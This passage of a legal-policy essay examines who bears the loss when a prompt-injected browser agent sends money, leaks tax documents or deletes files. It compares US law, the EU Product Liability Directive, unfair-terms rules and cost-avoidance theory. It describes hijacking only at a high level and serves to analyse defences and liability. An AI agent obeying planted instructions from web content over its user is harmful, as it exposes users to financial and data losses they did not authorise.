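A warning still has some legal value. A court can consider it when deciding whether a design was reasonable, and may reduce the compensation of a user who ignored it. For dangers that have no reasonable fix, an adequate warning may be all the law requires. A developer would probably argue that prompt injection is one of these dangers. That argument is good for the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, which nobody knows how to remove completely. It is weaker for the $2,000 transfer, because separate software could require the user's approval for any payment to a new recipient, and developers already build comparable controls into their products.

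But users face other obstacles to recovering their money. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Most states also bar product liability claims for purely financial losses. A user whose agent gives away $2,000 would therefore usually have to rely on consumer protection statutes or on the contract, with its low limit on compensation. Many online services also require arbitration and prohibit class actions, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000.

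The principle that a warning does not excuse an unreasonable design is useful for judging developers, but American users may rarely be able to enforce it.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, removes some of these obstacles. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Agents released earlier remain under the 1985 directive it replaces, although an update that substantially changes an agent may count as a new product.

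Developers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the directive, so a clause such as "at your own risk" would not defeat a claim. Warnings don't make a defective product safe either. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must ask whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

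A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A developer that has publicly called prompt injection an unsolved problem would have difficulty using this defence, because its warning shows that the problem was already known. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability for a defect, but the user's own fault can, so a user who ignores a clear warning might receive less compensation.

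The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover some of the losses browser agents seem most likely to cause.

| What a hijacked agent does | Can the user claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Sends €2,000 to a stranger | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Forwards tax documents to an attacker | No, a breach of privacy is not enough, though data protection law may help |
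| Permanently deletes family photos | Yes, if a defect caused the loss and the user can't restore them for free |
| Permanently deletes a freelancer's client files | No, the data was for professional use |

A European user may therefore have a stronger product liability claim for lost photos than for lost savings.

### Unfair contract terms in the EU

The EU's rules on unfair contract terms may matter more for the missing €2,000. Under a 1993 directive, as Pandit and colleagues explain, a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and creates a significant imbalance between the company and the consumer that harms the consumer. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a consumer's rights when the company performs the contract badly.

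Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms are potentially unfair because they make consumers liable for outputs that consumers can't fully control. An output depends on the user's request, but also on the company's model and the instructions the company adds. The argument is stronger when an attacker hijacks a browser agent, because the attacker then supplies the instruction that causes the loss.

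However, this is the researchers' interpretation, not a court ruling. The only term they call unfair outright is DeepSeek's clause applying Chinese law to European customers. Most of the other companies limit their disclaimers to what the law allows, which may help them hold up in court. Pandit and colleagues object that this leaves consumers to work out what the law allows.

Removing an unfair term would not by itself get the user's money back. The user would still need to show that the developer had breached the contract or broken another law, perhaps because the agent was less secure than a customer could reasonably expect. The rules on unfair terms protect only consumers, so an accountant who used an agent for work could not rely on them.

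### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Much of this law is untested or leaves losses uncovered, so courts and legislators will have to decide who should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a financial reason to prevent them, and nobody has to pay for a more expensive precaution.

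Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use an agent and each year one in a thousand loses $2,000 to an attack. Together, those who are attacked lose $2 million a year.

| Precaution | Cost in the first year | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Every user spends ten hours supervising the agent, with time valued at $20 an hour | $200 million | $1 million |
| Every user spends ten minutes setting up a separate account with a small balance | $3.3 million | $1.8 million |
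| The developer requires approval for payments to new recipients | $700,000, including users' time | $1.6 million |

On these figures, only the developer's control is worth its cost in the first year. A developer that had to refund losses would save money by adding it. If users bore the losses, the developer would have much less reason to add it, unless customers were likely to switch to a safer product. The control would still leave $400,000 of losses, which the developer could cover by charging each user 40 cents a year, much like insurance.

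Other cases favour putting the loss on the user. Someone who keeps their life savings in the account an agent uses can avoid a large loss by moving most of the money elsewhere, and the developer may not know how much is there. If the developer refunded every loss, some people would take less care, and a few might send money to a friend and blame the agent.

Regulation E handles a similar problem by dividing responsibility between customers and banks. Customers can easily check their statements and report a theft, so their share of the loss is limited to $50 if they report promptly and can rise if they delay. Banks bear most of the remaining loss because they are better placed to detect and block suspicious transfers. Anthropic instead limits its own share to $100 or the amount the user has paid, and leaves the rest with the user.

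### Blame and control

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, gives another reason for caution about holding users responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

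One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them alone overlooks how automation had changed their work and left them less practised at flying manually.

A browser agent can put its user in a similar position. If the agent displays only a request to continue, a user who clicks "Allow" is the last human involved in the payment, and the developer can point to that click. In experiments, many people missed attacks even when an alert interrupted them. The user may also be worse off than the pilots, because investigators examined the causes of the crash before assigning responsibility, while a developer's terms put the loss on the user before anything has gone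 wrong.

Developers can reply that users have more control than the pilots Elish wrote about. They choose the task, the accounts the agent can reach and how much it may do without asking. Nobody has to give an agent access to a bank account, and limiting its access is the most dependable precaution. If someone turns off every approval, leaves a savings account logged in and sends the agent to unfamiliar sites, other customers could fairly object to covering that person's losses through higher prices.

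This reply is persuasive when the user has made an informed choice, but weaker when the user has only kept the default settings or followed the developer's suggestion to use the agent for paying bills. And a user who agrees to give an agent access does not agree to every payment an attacker might cause it to make.

A person who uses an AI agent chooses its task and level of access, as an employer does when hiring a bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper misuses the account, the bank may be entitled to leave the loss with the employer, who can then sue the bookkeeper. The agent's user has less recourse, because an agent cannot be sued and its developer has limited how much it will pay. The comparison gives banks a reason not to refund every mistaken payment, but it does not justify limiting what the developer pays.

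Contracts can assign losses based on users' choices about safeguards. Treude found that OpenAI promises to cover some legal claims against business customers over its models' output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Developers could make a similar promise to consumers, refunding losses from a hijacked agent if the user had kept the recommended safeguards on. Users who had knowingly turned them off would bear their own losses.
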